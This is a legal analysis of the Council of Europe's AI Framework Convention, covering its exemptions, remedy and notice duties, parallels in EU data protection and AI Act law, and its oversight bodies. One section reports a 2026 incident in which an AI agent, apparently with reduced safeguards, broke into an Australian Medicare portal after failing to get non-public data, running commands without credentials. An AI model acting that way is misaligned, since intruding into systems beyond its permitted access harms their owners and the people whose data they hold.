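A Party that did nothing would breach the clause, so critics go slightly too far when they say it lets states exempt companies. But they are right about the likely consequence for a person with a complaint against a company, who may have nobody to sue even if the state has complied with the treaty.

### National security and defence

A Party is not required to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests. According to the Explanatory Report, this exemption applies regardless of who carries out the activities, so a company analysing intercepted messages for an intelligence agency can fall outside the treaty. The treaty still covers ordinary police work that does not involve national security. If a government buys a face recognition system both to catch foreign spies and to find shoplifters, it can exempt only the search for spies.

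Exempt security activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. One December 2023 proposal would have exempted them only "if" governments conducted them lawfully. The final text exempts them "with the understanding that" governments do so. A claimant could argue that an unlawful surveillance programme loses the exemption. The softer wording makes that argument harder, although the claimant could still rely directly on the right to privacy. The negotiators also rejected a proposal to protect whatever measures a Party "determines are necessary" for its security, so a government's description of an activity as a security measure should not be enough to exempt it.

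Article 3(4) puts "matters relating to national defence" entirely outside the treaty, in language borrowed from the Council of Europe's founding statute. A Party may choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence services, but the treaty does not cover an army's targeting system even if the government wants it to. Other international law, including the law of war, still applies to both.

### Research and unreleased systems

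Article 3(3) excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use". This is narrower than the July 2023 draft, which excluded research on any AI system. The treaty still applies to unreleased systems if developers carry out "testing or similar activities" in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

If a laboratory trains a medical model on synthetic records, using computers with no outside connection, the treaty excludes that work. If the laboratory then tries the model on real patients and lets it influence their treatment, the exception to this exclusion probably brings the trial within the treaty, even though the model is not yet on sale. The Explanatory Report indicates that when a system reaches users, its design and development should in principle comply with the treaty too, so a developer cannot safely ignore the treaty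 until release.

Two other provisions apply even to excluded research, though neither gives individuals anything they can enforce. Article 13 calls on Parties to enable controlled testing environments under official supervision. Article 25(2) provides for Parties to exchange information about significant risks, including those that arise in research.

### The Australian Medicare portal breach

An incident in June 2026 shows how hard the research exclusion can be to apply. OpenAI had set an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual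 safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

The agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. The company had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach.

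Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September and called it unacceptable. He said the government would take urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Australia helped negotiate the Framework Convention but has not signed it. If the treaty had been in force and Australia had been a Party, Australia would have owed only the duty to address risks and impacts in the way its declaration specified, because OpenAI was a private company acting for no government.

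OpenAI could have argued that its work was research on an unreleased system. The company says the incident happened "during internal training and evaluation", which supports that argument. Coker's account is less helpful to OpenAI, because it describes a research team using the agent to find out about spending on medicines. If staff mainly wanted the figures, they were using an AI system rather than researching one. The agent's missing safeguards do not settle whether the system was unreleased. A company can remove the safeguards from a model it already sells, and the treaty does not specify whether such a version counts as a system "not yet made available for use".

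Even if the agent was unreleased, the exception for risky testing probably applies. It requires only a potential to interfere with human rights, so it can apply even though the stolen files contained no patient records. OpenAI gave an agent with reduced safeguards access to the live internet, and the agent searched for non-public medical data. If it had found a similar weakness in a server that held medical histories, it could have invaded many people's privacy.

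The exclusion seems likely to still protect some tests under this reading. The best argument against the reading is that almost any test on the open internet could go wrong somehow, so the exception might leave the exclusion with almost nothing to cover. But developers could stay within the exclusion by testing agents in closed environments or blocking them from other people's systems. A court could also consider how the company ran the test, including whether anyone was watching the agent, instead of asking only whether harm was conceivable.

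OpenAI is an American company, and Article 3 also does not specify whether a Party must address risks from tests that a company runs abroad. The server and the people at risk were in Australia, which is a fairly good reason to include such tests. An EU country might have had more trouble if an agent had broken into one of its portals, because the EU's declaration concerns companies that market or use AI systems in the Union, and the AI Act has its own research exemption.

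The treaty would probably have covered the breach, but it would not have given Australians a claim against OpenAI. The government could have argued that its criminal laws on unauthorised computer access already addressed the risk. Critics could have replied that these laws fit the case badly because they generally punish intentional access, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI intended it. They could also have cited the twelve weeks of silence as evidence that Australia needed a reporting rule. But Article 3 leaves the choice of measures to the government, and a court would have been reluctant to order it to adopt a reporting rule.

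If the United States had been a Party too, Article 25(2) would have given the two governments a reason to share information about the breach, even if it counted as excluded research. But the American government may have had nothing to share until OpenAI reported the breach.

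## The treaty's right to a remedy

A person harmed by an AI system that the Framework Convention covers would turn first to Chapter IV, which has two articles. Article 14 deals with remedies and the information people need to use them, and Article 15 with procedural safeguards and notice that a person is interacting with an AI system. Both articles place obligations on states, and courts are unlikely to give them direct effect, so in practice the person needs a domestic law that provides these protections.

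Suppose a man applies for housing benefit. The benefits office uses an AI system that compares each application with past fraud cases, and the system gives his file a risk score of 82 out of 100. An official sees the score and refuses the benefit. The refusal letter gives no reason except that he has not shown he meets the conditions. He does not learn about the score, or that the system counted the income of a flatmate who moved out a year ago.

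### Remedies, records and complaints under Article 14

Each Party must have measures that ensure "accessible and effective remedies" for human rights violations resulting from AI. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, an effective remedy can directly put the situation right, and an accessible one has enough procedural safeguards to be meaningful to the person. The man would not have an effective remedy if he could complain only to an ombudsman who could only write reports. If a tribunal could overturn the refusal but he had to prove the error without seeing his file, the remedy would be effective but hardly accessible.

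The promise covers only "violations of human rights". Wrongly refusing a benefit breaches the country's social security law, but it does not always violate a human right. The man would have to link the refusal to a human right, such as the right to property. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, that right can protect a benefit if the person meets the legal conditions for it. He may not need to do this in countries where he can appeal against any unlawful refusal.

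Article 14(2) adds three supporting duties. The first requires parties to ensure that relevant information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and about how those systems are used, is documented and provided to authorised bodies. Affected people need receive this information only "where appropriate and applicable".

Article 14(2)(b) also requires the information to be sufficient for people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". The phrase "substantially informed" is the most useful in the chapter for someone like the housing applicant. The Explanatory Report adds that the information should be clear, meaningful and usable in proceedings, so the office could not satisfy the duty by sending him the program's source code. He must also be able to contest the use of the system itself, "where relevant and appropriate". He could then argue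 both that his score was wrong and that the office should not score housing applications for fraud at all.

The office might object that fraudsters would exploit any information it released, and the Explanatory Report allows exceptions for public order, security and other important public interests. But the office could tell the man what it had recorded about his household without revealing how much weight the system gives each fact, so the objection justifies withholding only some of the information.

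Article 14(2)(c) requires "an effective possibility" to complain to competent authorities. These may include the treaty's oversight mechanism, according to paragraph 100 of the Explanatory Report (which refers to Article 25 by mistake; the mechanism is in Article 26). The treaty sets no deadline for an answer and does not require the authority to have the power to reverse a decision.

The same paragraph states that effective redress may "in some situations" include complaints by public interest organisations, but it leaves this to each Party's domestic law. If a tenants' charity found outdated flatmate records in 500 files, the treaty itself would not give it standing. This matters because an organisation that sees many files is much more likely to notice a pattern than any one applicant.

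### Human review and notice under Article 15

The Explanatory Report describes the procedural safeguards in Article 15(1) as existing safeguards that must keep working when AI is involved. Its main example is human review, before or after the decision, by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Officials arguably lack that authority if the benefits office gives them two minutes per file and makes them ask a manager before departing from a score.

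Article 15(2) covers telling people that they are interacting with an AI system rather than a human. It is weaker because Parties need only "seek to ensure" notice "as appropriate for the context". According to the Explanatory Report, a chatbot on a government website would probably require notice, but a police operation would not if notice would defeat its purpose.

This paragraph does not help the housing applicant, because he never interacted with the scoring system. He filled in a form, which the system processed later. If the treaty entitles him to learn about the score, it does so under Article 14(2). The office could rely on the words "where appropriate and applicable" to justify not telling him. He could answer that information that omits the main reason for a decision cannot be sufficient to contest it, and this seems the better reading.

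### How a government can narrow these duties

Article 14(1) binds each Party only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" and only in a way consistent with its domestic legal system. A state normally cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, but this wording partly allows it. A government could refuse to create a new tribunal or a class action because one would not fit its legal system, though it would struggle to defend having no remedy at all.

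Read literally, the reference to international obligations requires few remedies from the EU, which is not itself a party to the European Convention on Human Rights and so has few international obligations to provide them. This probably matters little in practice, because Article 47 of the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a remedy before a tribunal to anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated.

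The thresholds give governments more discretion. Each Party decides whether a system's effect on human rights is "significant" and may define when a system has "substantially informed" a decision, according to the Explanatory Report. A government could define the latter phrase to cover only cases where the official would have decided differently without the system. The benefits office would then reply that its official had read the whole file, and the man would have trouble proving otherwise.

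Both judgments must be consistent with the Party's human rights law, which generally has no such thresholds. A minor violation of privacy entitles the victim to a remedy under the European Convention, though the remedy may be modest. Article 21 of the AI treaty protects existing rights, so a government could not use the word "significantly" to refuse a remedy it already owes.

### Whether the articles add to the European Convention

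Article 13 of the European Convention guarantees an effective remedy before a national authority to anyone with an arguable claim that the state has violated a Convention right. The authority need not be a court, but it must be able to examine the substance of the complaint and grant appropriate relief. All 46 Council of Europe members already have this duty, so Articles 14 and 15 of the AI treaty matter to them only if those articles require more than Article 13 does.

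There is a good case that they do not. Article 14(1) requires remedies only where other obligations already do, and its wording deliberately follows Article 13. Paragraph 13 of the Explanatory Report, which disclaims new human rights obligations, also supports this view.

Existing law also gives some people access to information. In *Feldbrugge v. the Netherlands* (1986), the authorities had stopped a woman's sickness allowance after deciding she was fit for work. The president of an appeals board rejected her challenge, relying on two medical experts' reports, without hearing her or letting her consult the reports. The European Court of Human Rights found that this violated her right to a fair hearing. If a tribunal relied on the housing applicant's risk score without showing it to him, he could make much the same argument without the AI treaty.

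Courts have also ruled on whole systems under existing law. In 2020 a court in The Hague considered SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil society groups had sued the state, which would not disclose the risk model. The court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because it was not transparent or verifiable enough, and declared the legislation non-binding. In the United States, disabled adults in Idaho challenged a formula that had cut their care budgets. The federal court in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) held that the formula was so unreliable that it violated their constitutional right to due process.

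The argument that the AI treaty adds something new depends on Article 14(2). Article 13 of the European Convention applies only once someone has an arguable claim, and people who don't know about a score will rarely have such a claim. The AI treaty's documentation duty applies earlier, to any system with the potential to affect human rights significantly, whether or not anyone has complained. A benefits office that kept no record of how its officials used scores might not violate Article 13, but the state would have trouble showing that it complied with Article 14(2)(a).

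The drafters seem to have recognised this. Paragraph 101 of the Explanatory Report refers to "specific new obligations". This can be reconciled with paragraph 13, which denies only new *human rights* obligations and, in the same sentence, describes Chapters II to VI as containing "various legally binding obligations". For example, a duty to keep records can be new even if it only helps people use rights they already have.

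A government could still object that Article 14(2) exists to support Article 14(1), so the information duties apply only where other international law already requires a remedy. But this reading would give the separate thresholds in Article 14(2) much less effect. The new duties also lack a rule on who may enforce them. On balance, the promise of a remedy adds almost nothing to Article 13. The duty to give people information adds something for those who have not yet reached a court, and the duty to document is mostly new.

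### The refused benefit under EU data protection law

In an EU country, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would give the housing applicant most of what Chapter IV promises. The GDPR has applied since 2018, but some of the AI Act's rules do not apply yet.

| Promise in Chapter IV | Main EU rule | When it applies to a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | AI Act, Chapter III | 2 December 2027 for new systems; 2 August 2030 for older ones |
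| Information to contest a decision | GDPR, Article 15; AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR now; Article 86 disputable |
| Complaint to an authority | GDPR, Article 77; AI Act, Article 85 | Both now |
| Human review | GDPR, Article 22 | Now |
| Notice of interaction with a machine | AI Act, Article 50(1) | Since 2 August 2026, through a duty on the system's provider |

GDPR Article 22 generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by EU or national law. A benefits office would normally rely on a national law, which must contain suitable safeguards, most obviously human review.

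The office would probably argue that Article 22 does not apply because an official signed the refusal. The Court of Justice limited this defence in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), a case about a German credit agency that supplied banks with scores for loan decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A public office that scores applicants and decides on their applications itself should not be in a better position than a bank that buys its scores. The man would need evidence that officials rely heavily on the scores, for example that they refuse nearly everyone who scores above 80.

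If Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person affected to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The customer asked the company that made the assessment to explain it, and the dispute continued after an Austrian court found the company's answer inadequate.

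The Court held that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company might instead show how far different data would have changed the result. The benefits office could therefore show the man what to contest by telling him that his score was 82 because its records included a flatmate's income, and that it would have been 35 without the flatmate.

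The Court also ruled on trade secrets, which matter when an office buys its software from a company. If disclosure might reveal a secret, the organisation must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. National law cannot automatically deny access because a trade secret is at stake. However, GDPR Article 23 lets legislatures restrict access for important public interests, including social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate, and an office worried about fraud would look for such a law.

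Even if the official decided independently, the man could request his personal data under Article 15 and have errors corrected under Article 16. Unless a restriction applied, the request should reveal the flatmate and probably the score, though not necessarily how the office used them.

He could complain in several places, but an appeal against the refusal is usually the quickest way to get the money, and complaining elsewhere first may not extend the deadline to appeal. He could also complain to the data protection authority, and if it neither handled the complaint nor informed him of its progress within three months, he could take the authority to court.

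The judge in the benefits appeal could normally annul the refusal and order a new decision made without the false record. Some countries let the judge award the benefit and back payments directly. Under the GDPR, a court can also order the office to disclose or correct data and to pay compensation. In *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that a claimant must prove actual damage, but non-material damage such as distress need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. A judge deciding one man's appeal is unlikely to stop the office from scoring everyone else. That would usually take a broader challenge like the one against SyRI.

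### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The tenants' charity could therefore complain in its own name. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 does not entitle the charity to a ruling or the applicants to compensation.

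The charity might also have nowhere to send its complaint. Governments had to appoint these authorities by August 2025, but a year later several had not appointed all of them, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by FPF, a privacy think tank.

Article 86 gives the refused loan applicant a right to an explanation from the bank. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include systems for assessing eligibility for public benefits. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so the right could help the housing applicant if the official had really considered his file and the GDPR's right to an explanation did not apply.

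Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the article therefore remains secondary to the GDPR and may have limited practical effect. That may be true of fully automated decisions, but Article 86 adds most when an official is involved in the process, as is often the case in public offices.

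The 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, make it hard to determine when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The amendment does not expressly postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* shows. However, the rule that makes an Annex III system "high-risk" is Article 6, which is in the postponed part of Chapter III.

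The housing applicant could argue that the legislature chose which sections to postpone and did not include Article 86. The amending regulation justifies the delay mainly by citing the lack of technical standards and national authorities, but an office can explain why it refused a benefit without either. The office could answer that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies.

The office also has a stronger argument in the amended Article 111(2). Apart from its prohibitions, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if the design later changes significantly. Public authorities using such systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply. According to a recital in the amending regulation, this grace period covers every unit of the same model if the first reached the market in time. An office could therefore buy a scoring system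 in 2029 whose design had not changed since 2027 and refuse an explanation under Article 86 for another year.

The same delays affect the duty in Article 26 of the Act to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) confirms that the notice rule in Article 50(1) has applied since that date, but this rule covers only systems that interact directly with people. If a chatbot helped the man fill in his application, he would have to be told that it was AI, but he might not be told for years that another system had scored the application.

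In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the civil society network EDRi criticised the postponement for delaying important safeguards. It welcomed the decision to keep fundamental rights impact assessments, which public bodies must carry out before using most high-risk systems, but warned that references to existing data protection assessments might narrow them. For the housing applicant, a narrow assessment might cover whether the office stored his data securely but not whether the scores wrongly deny people homes.

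### Collective claims

The EU's Representative Actions Directive (2020/1828) provides part of what the treaty leaves to domestic law. It lets qualified entities, typically government-designated consumer organisations, sue businesses that harm consumers' collective interests by breaking listed EU laws. The list includes the GDPR, and Article 110 of the AI Act adds that Act. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, Article 110 has applied since 27 July 2026.

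A qualified entity can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without a mandate from each consumer or proof that anyone lost money. It can also seek compensation for consumers, and each country decides whether they must opt in or are included unless they opt out. If a bank refused thousands of loans using an unexplained scoring model, a consumer organisation could ask a court to order the bank to give the explanations the GDPR requires.

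The directive probably does not help the tenants' charity, because it covers claims by consumers against traders, and a benefits office deciding on entitlements is not normally a trader. GDPR Article 80 is a better route. It lets people authorise a suitable non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them, against public bodies as well as companies. Member states may also let such organisations act without this authorisation. Where they have not, the charity would have to find the affected applicants and persuade them to sign, which is difficult if the office has never told them about their scores.

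### Compensation from the software maker

The man might also want to sue the company that made the scoring system. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for harm caused by a defect without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers only products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

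A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. These powers could greatly help someone injured by a faulty diagnostic system.

The directive is much less useful to the housing applicant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal, non-professional data. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as the refusal of a benefit, and discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself. If he lost his flat and was diagnosed with depression as a result, he could in theory claim for the illness, but he would still have to persuade a court that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect.

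The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have been more relevant because it covered claims based on fault, which can include financial loss and discrimination where national law allows. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. A claim against the software maker for the lost benefit therefore depends on national liability law, under which the man would usually have to prove that the company was at fault and that this fault led to the refusal.

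## The treaty's oversight bodies and state reports

A public authority could investigate a system that scores housing applicants on behalf of everyone it affects, even if an individual applicant never wins compensation from the software maker. Article 26 of the Framework Convention requires each Party to have at least one independent and impartial body that oversees compliance with the treaty and has the powers, expertise and resources to do so. The Explanatory Report encourages governments to review the supervisory bodies they already have, so few countries are likely to create a new one.

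### What counts as oversight

Article 8 of the treaty also requires oversight, and the treaty's commentary mentions human oversight of particular decisions. Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, distinguishes institutional supervision of AI, which Article 8 covers, from a person's direct review of a system's output in one case. In the benefits office, human review would mean that an official checked the man's score of 82 and had the authority to ignore it. A law requiring yearly audits of the scoring system would be an oversight requirement under Article 8. The Article 26 body would check whether the country was complying with the treaty and might report that the country had no audit law.

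Governments can satisfy Article 8 fairly easily. According to the Council of Europe, oversight under that article can consist of ethical guidelines, certification programmes or whistleblower protection. Article 26 requires an institution, so even with good guidelines, a country with no body to supervise compliance would breach Article 26.

Human review has the weakest basis in the treaty. The negotiators removed the right to it in July 2023, and by December they had also dropped a duty to offer people, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human. In April 2024 the Parliamentary Assembly unanimously asked for a reference to human review, without success. Amoroso concludes that the treaty does not make human review mandatory, because it appears only in the Explanatory Report, which uses the word "should". But Amoroso also argues that existing human rights law may require it, because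 states must protect people from foreseeable harm and a person can catch errors that an AI system cannot recognise. This argument is most convincing when the official knows something that the system does not, such as that a flatmate has moved out. An official who sees only the same outdated record will probably repeat the mistake.

### Whether the body could act against its own ministry

Article 26(2) requires each country's oversight body to have enough powers and resources to oversee the treaty's obligations "as given effect by the Parties". This seems to mean that the body supervises whatever measures its government has chosen. If the government relies on a voluntary code for private lenders, the body may have only the code to supervise, and it could not fine a bank for ignoring it. The Explanatory Report supports this reading because it applies the quoted words to the whole article. Article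 26(1) does not contain them, however, so a critic could argue that the body should also be able to report that the code is too weak to satisfy the treaty. A country is free to give its body this wider role.

The treaty's standard of independence is also flexible. The Explanatory Report calls for "a sufficient degree of distance" from the relevant people in the executive and the legislature, and allows oversight functions "embedded within particular government bodies". A country could therefore try to designate a unit inside the same ministry that runs the benefits office. The unit could act against the ministry if a statute protected its head from dismissal and let them open investigations, see files and publish findings without the minister's approval. Without such a statute, the minister could end an awkward inquiry by moving the staff to other work.

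Inspectors general in the United States work inside federal departments, and the law generally bars department heads from stopping their audits. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about seventeen of them. That September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful because the president had not given Congress the required notice and reasons, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors.

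EU data protection law sets a stricter standard, "complete independence". In *Commission v Austria* (C-614/10, 2012), the Court of Justice held that Austria's data protection authority did not meet it, although the law protected its members from instructions. The authority's managing member was a federal official with a superior, its office belonged to the Federal Chancellery, and the Chancellor could demand information about its work at any time. Such an authority might well satisfy the Explanatory Report. More independent authorities sometimes act against ministries. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration, which is part of the finance ministry, €2.75 million for unlawfully processing the nationality of childcare benefit applicants.

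### The likely bodies and their powers

Data protection authorities are probably the strongest candidates in Europe to serve as the treaty's oversight bodies. Under the GDPR they can demand information, carry out audits and order an organisation to stop using personal data. They can fine companies, and each EU country decides whether they can also fine public authorities. But they can act only when a system processes personal data, and a program that sends police patrols to particular districts might not use any.

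Equality bodies, which deal with discrimination, could cover some of these cases. Two EU directives of 2024 require governments to give these bodies access to evidence and a role in court proceedings. National human rights institutions cover more subjects but usually have less power. They investigate, advise and publish reports, but most cannot issue binding orders. The Swiss institution, which opened in 2023, cannot handle individual complaints. If Switzerland gave it the Article 26 role without changing its powers, critics could fairly say that it lacked the "necessary powers" the treaty requires.

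Article 77 of the EU AI Act gives additional powers to public bodies that enforce fundamental rights law. If the documents don't show whether a high-risk AI system has violated fundamental rights, such a body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of the system, according to the commentary *Article 77* (2024). If the tenants' charity suspected that the benefits office's system gave foreign applicants higher scores, it could ask an equality body to request a test. The equality body would still need other laws to impose a penalty, because Article 77 concerns information and testing.

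Originally, these bodies could request documents directly. The AI Omnibus changed this when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). Under the final text (Council of the European Union, 2026), they must send Article 77 requests to the market surveillance authority, which must give them access "without undue delay" and, where necessary, obtain the documents from the company or office that has them.

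Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, had opposed this change in a joint statement in March. They warned that market surveillance authorities might delay or filter information, and that the change could conflict with equality bodies' right under EU law to gather evidence. The Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, sent the statement to senators with its *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). The Irish human rights commission, IHREC, raised a similar concern about "procedural gatekeeping" in its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*.

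The final text addresses part of this criticism. Its recitals confirm that fundamental rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to demand information directly, so a data protection authority can still demand it from the benefits office. A human rights institution without such a power depends on the market surveillance authority, which could be a serious problem if that authority answers to a minister and the documents concern a government system.

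The documents may also be missing. Article 77 has applied since August 2026, but the AI Act's high-risk rules have been postponed, which delays most of the technical documentation for systems like the benefits office's. Until those rules apply, a body investigating the scores may have to rely on data protection law or on whatever records the office has chosen to keep.

### Missing bodies and missing money

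EU countries had to identify their fundamental rights bodies under Article 77 of the AI Act by 2 November 2024. Six months after the deadline, 25 of the 27 countries had named a total of 210 bodies, according to the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2025). The other two countries were Italy and Hungary (Kroet, 2025).

Naming many oversight bodies does not necessarily make oversight strong. Ireland named nine, including its data protection and human rights commissions, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces, according to Irish Legal News' *No additional funding provided to bodies gaining AI regulation powers*. In July 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked all nine whether they had received extra resources. None of the seven that replied had, according to the Law Society Gazette's *More resources needed for AI regulators* (2025). The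 human rights commission (IHREC) later told a parliamentary committee that it needed dedicated funding over several years, according to the Law Society Gazette's *AI office should be independent*.

The funding problem remained in May 2026, when the commission was still asking legislators to give the nine bodies proper powers and resources. IHREC's *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation* (2026) also criticised the government's plan for a central AI Office under ministerial control. The AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce it to be independent, so the commission's objection had a good legal basis as well as a political one.

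Shortages may be worse outside the EU. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, suggests that some smaller states may lack the resources to build effective oversight bodies, while larger ones may choose a minimal approach. The Framework Convention doesn't require governments to publish the names of their Article 26 bodies or notify the Council of Europe of them, so in some countries a person with a complaint may be unable to find out which body is responsible.

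### Reports and meetings between governments

Governments will supervise one another through the Conference of the Parties, which consists of their representatives. Article 24 requires each Party to report to the Conference within two years of becoming a Party, and periodically after that. The reports must explain how the Party has applied the treaty to public authorities and addressed risks from private companies. Because the treaty is not yet in force, no report will be due before 2029. The EU will be the Party for its 27 member states, so it may cover all of them in a single report.

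The treaty does not specify how detailed the reports must be or whether governments must publish them. The Conference will decide the format and process under its rules of procedure, which it must adopt by consensus within a year of entry into force. According to Hoxtell, the countries that ratify early will therefore have a decisive influence. But the consensus requirement also lets one reluctant government hold out for a weak reporting system.

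The Conference may recommend how Parties should interpret and apply the treaty. The Explanatory Report describes these recommendations as non-binding, although Parties should take them into account in good faith. They could still help a claimant. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice accepted that the International Whaling Commission's non-binding recommendations could be relevant to interpreting the whaling treaty if the Commission had adopted them by consensus or unanimously. If the Conference agreed that "sufficient" information under Article 14 includes a person's risk score, the housing applicant could cite that recommendation to a judge interpreting a similar domestic rule.

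If one Party believes that another has broken the treaty, the two can ask the Conference to help with the negotiations that Article 29 requires, but its role is only consultative. Neither can take the other to an international court under the treaty unless both agree. A government also has little reason to start a dispute over how another country treats its own benefit claimants, especially if it uses similar software.

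### What GREVIO adds to the Istanbul Convention

The Council of Europe has built stronger supervision into other treaties. Under the Istanbul Convention on violence against women, in force since 2014, a group of independent experts called GREVIO monitors each country. GREVIO reads the government's report, takes information from civil society groups and national human rights institutions, and can visit the country before publishing its own findings. If it receives reliable information about a serious, urgent problem, it can open a special inquiry without waiting for the next report.

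Neither GREVIO nor the AI treaty's Conference decides individual complaints, but GREVIO's work can still affect individual cases. In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), a mother complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the authorities had not protected her son from his violent father, who had shot him at school. GREVIO sent the court written comments. The court found no violation, but it drew on those comments when it explained how authorities must assess the risk of domestic violence.

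Nobody has an equivalent role under the Framework Convention. If the Dutch government had reported on SyRI, the fraud detection system that a court in The Hague rejected in 2020, it could have described the system's legal basis and omitted the secrecy of its risk model. An expert group could have asked the organisations that sued the state for their account. The Conference can hold public hearings and may propose ways to involve experts. The Parties could therefore partly correct this weakness without amending the treaty, but they would have to agree to let outsiders examine their conduct.

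Countries may be more willing to join a treaty overseen by the Conference than one that subjects them to outside inspectors. But a person harmed by an AI system gains little from a large membership if each government mainly reports its own successes.

### Taking a government to court over a missing body

If a country designates no oversight body, the treaty alone probably would not give the tenants' charity a claim, because Article 26 is unlikely to have direct effect. In the United Kingdom, the charity could seek judicial review only if an act of Parliament required the government to designate a body.

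In an EU country, the charity could rely on the AI Act's duty to designate Article 77 bodies instead. Its best precedent is *Janecek* (C-237/07, 2008). A man who lived on a busy road in Munich wanted the authorities to draw up an action plan against air pollution, as an EU directive required when levels risked exceeding the legal limit. The Court of Justice held that people directly concerned by the risk could go to a national court to obtain a plan. The authorities had considerable discretion over its contents, but they had to produce one. The charity could likewise argue that a government may choose its fundamental rights bodies but cannot refuse to name any.

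The government would answer that the air quality rules protected the health of identifiable residents, whereas Article 77 organises cooperation between authorities. A recital in the AI Omnibus supports this argument by describing the article as a "governance mechanism". But the same recital says the mechanism helps public bodies protect fundamental rights, which belong to individuals. If the government has named no authorities, the charity has a reasonable case, particularly if it represents tenants whose applications a high-risk system has scored.

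A government that names a powerless body would be harder to challenge. In *Peter Paul* (C-222/02, 2004), savers who lost money when a German bank failed sued the state for supervising it badly. The Court of Justice held that the EU banking directives gave them no right to have the authorities take supervisory measures in their interest. A court could easily reach the same conclusion about an equality body with two employees and no technical expert. If the law guaranteed the body's independence or its access to evidence, the charity would do better to challenge a specific breach, such as a minister's order to abandon an investigation, than to ask a judge to decide how much money the body needs.

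Human rights law may offer another way to challenge weak oversight. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the editor of an aviation magazine challenged a system that gave the security services direct access to mobile phone communications. The European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated his right to privacy, even though he could not prove that anyone had listened to his calls. One reason was that the prosecutors who supervised the system were not independent enough and had limited powers. People affected by a secret government AI system could make a similar argument without relying on Article 26. The argument would be less persuasive if the government had disclosed the system and people could effectively challenge it in court.

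An EU resident could also complain to the European Commission, which can sue a member state for failing to appoint the bodies that the AI Act requires. If the state ignored the resulting judgment, the Court of Justice could impose a financial penalty. But the Commission decides whether to sue, and the resident cannot force it to.

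## The Seoul commitments as promises by companies

Unlike the treaty, the Seoul commitments are promises by companies. A critic who thinks a company has broken its commitments has to show what it promised and why a court should enforce that promise.

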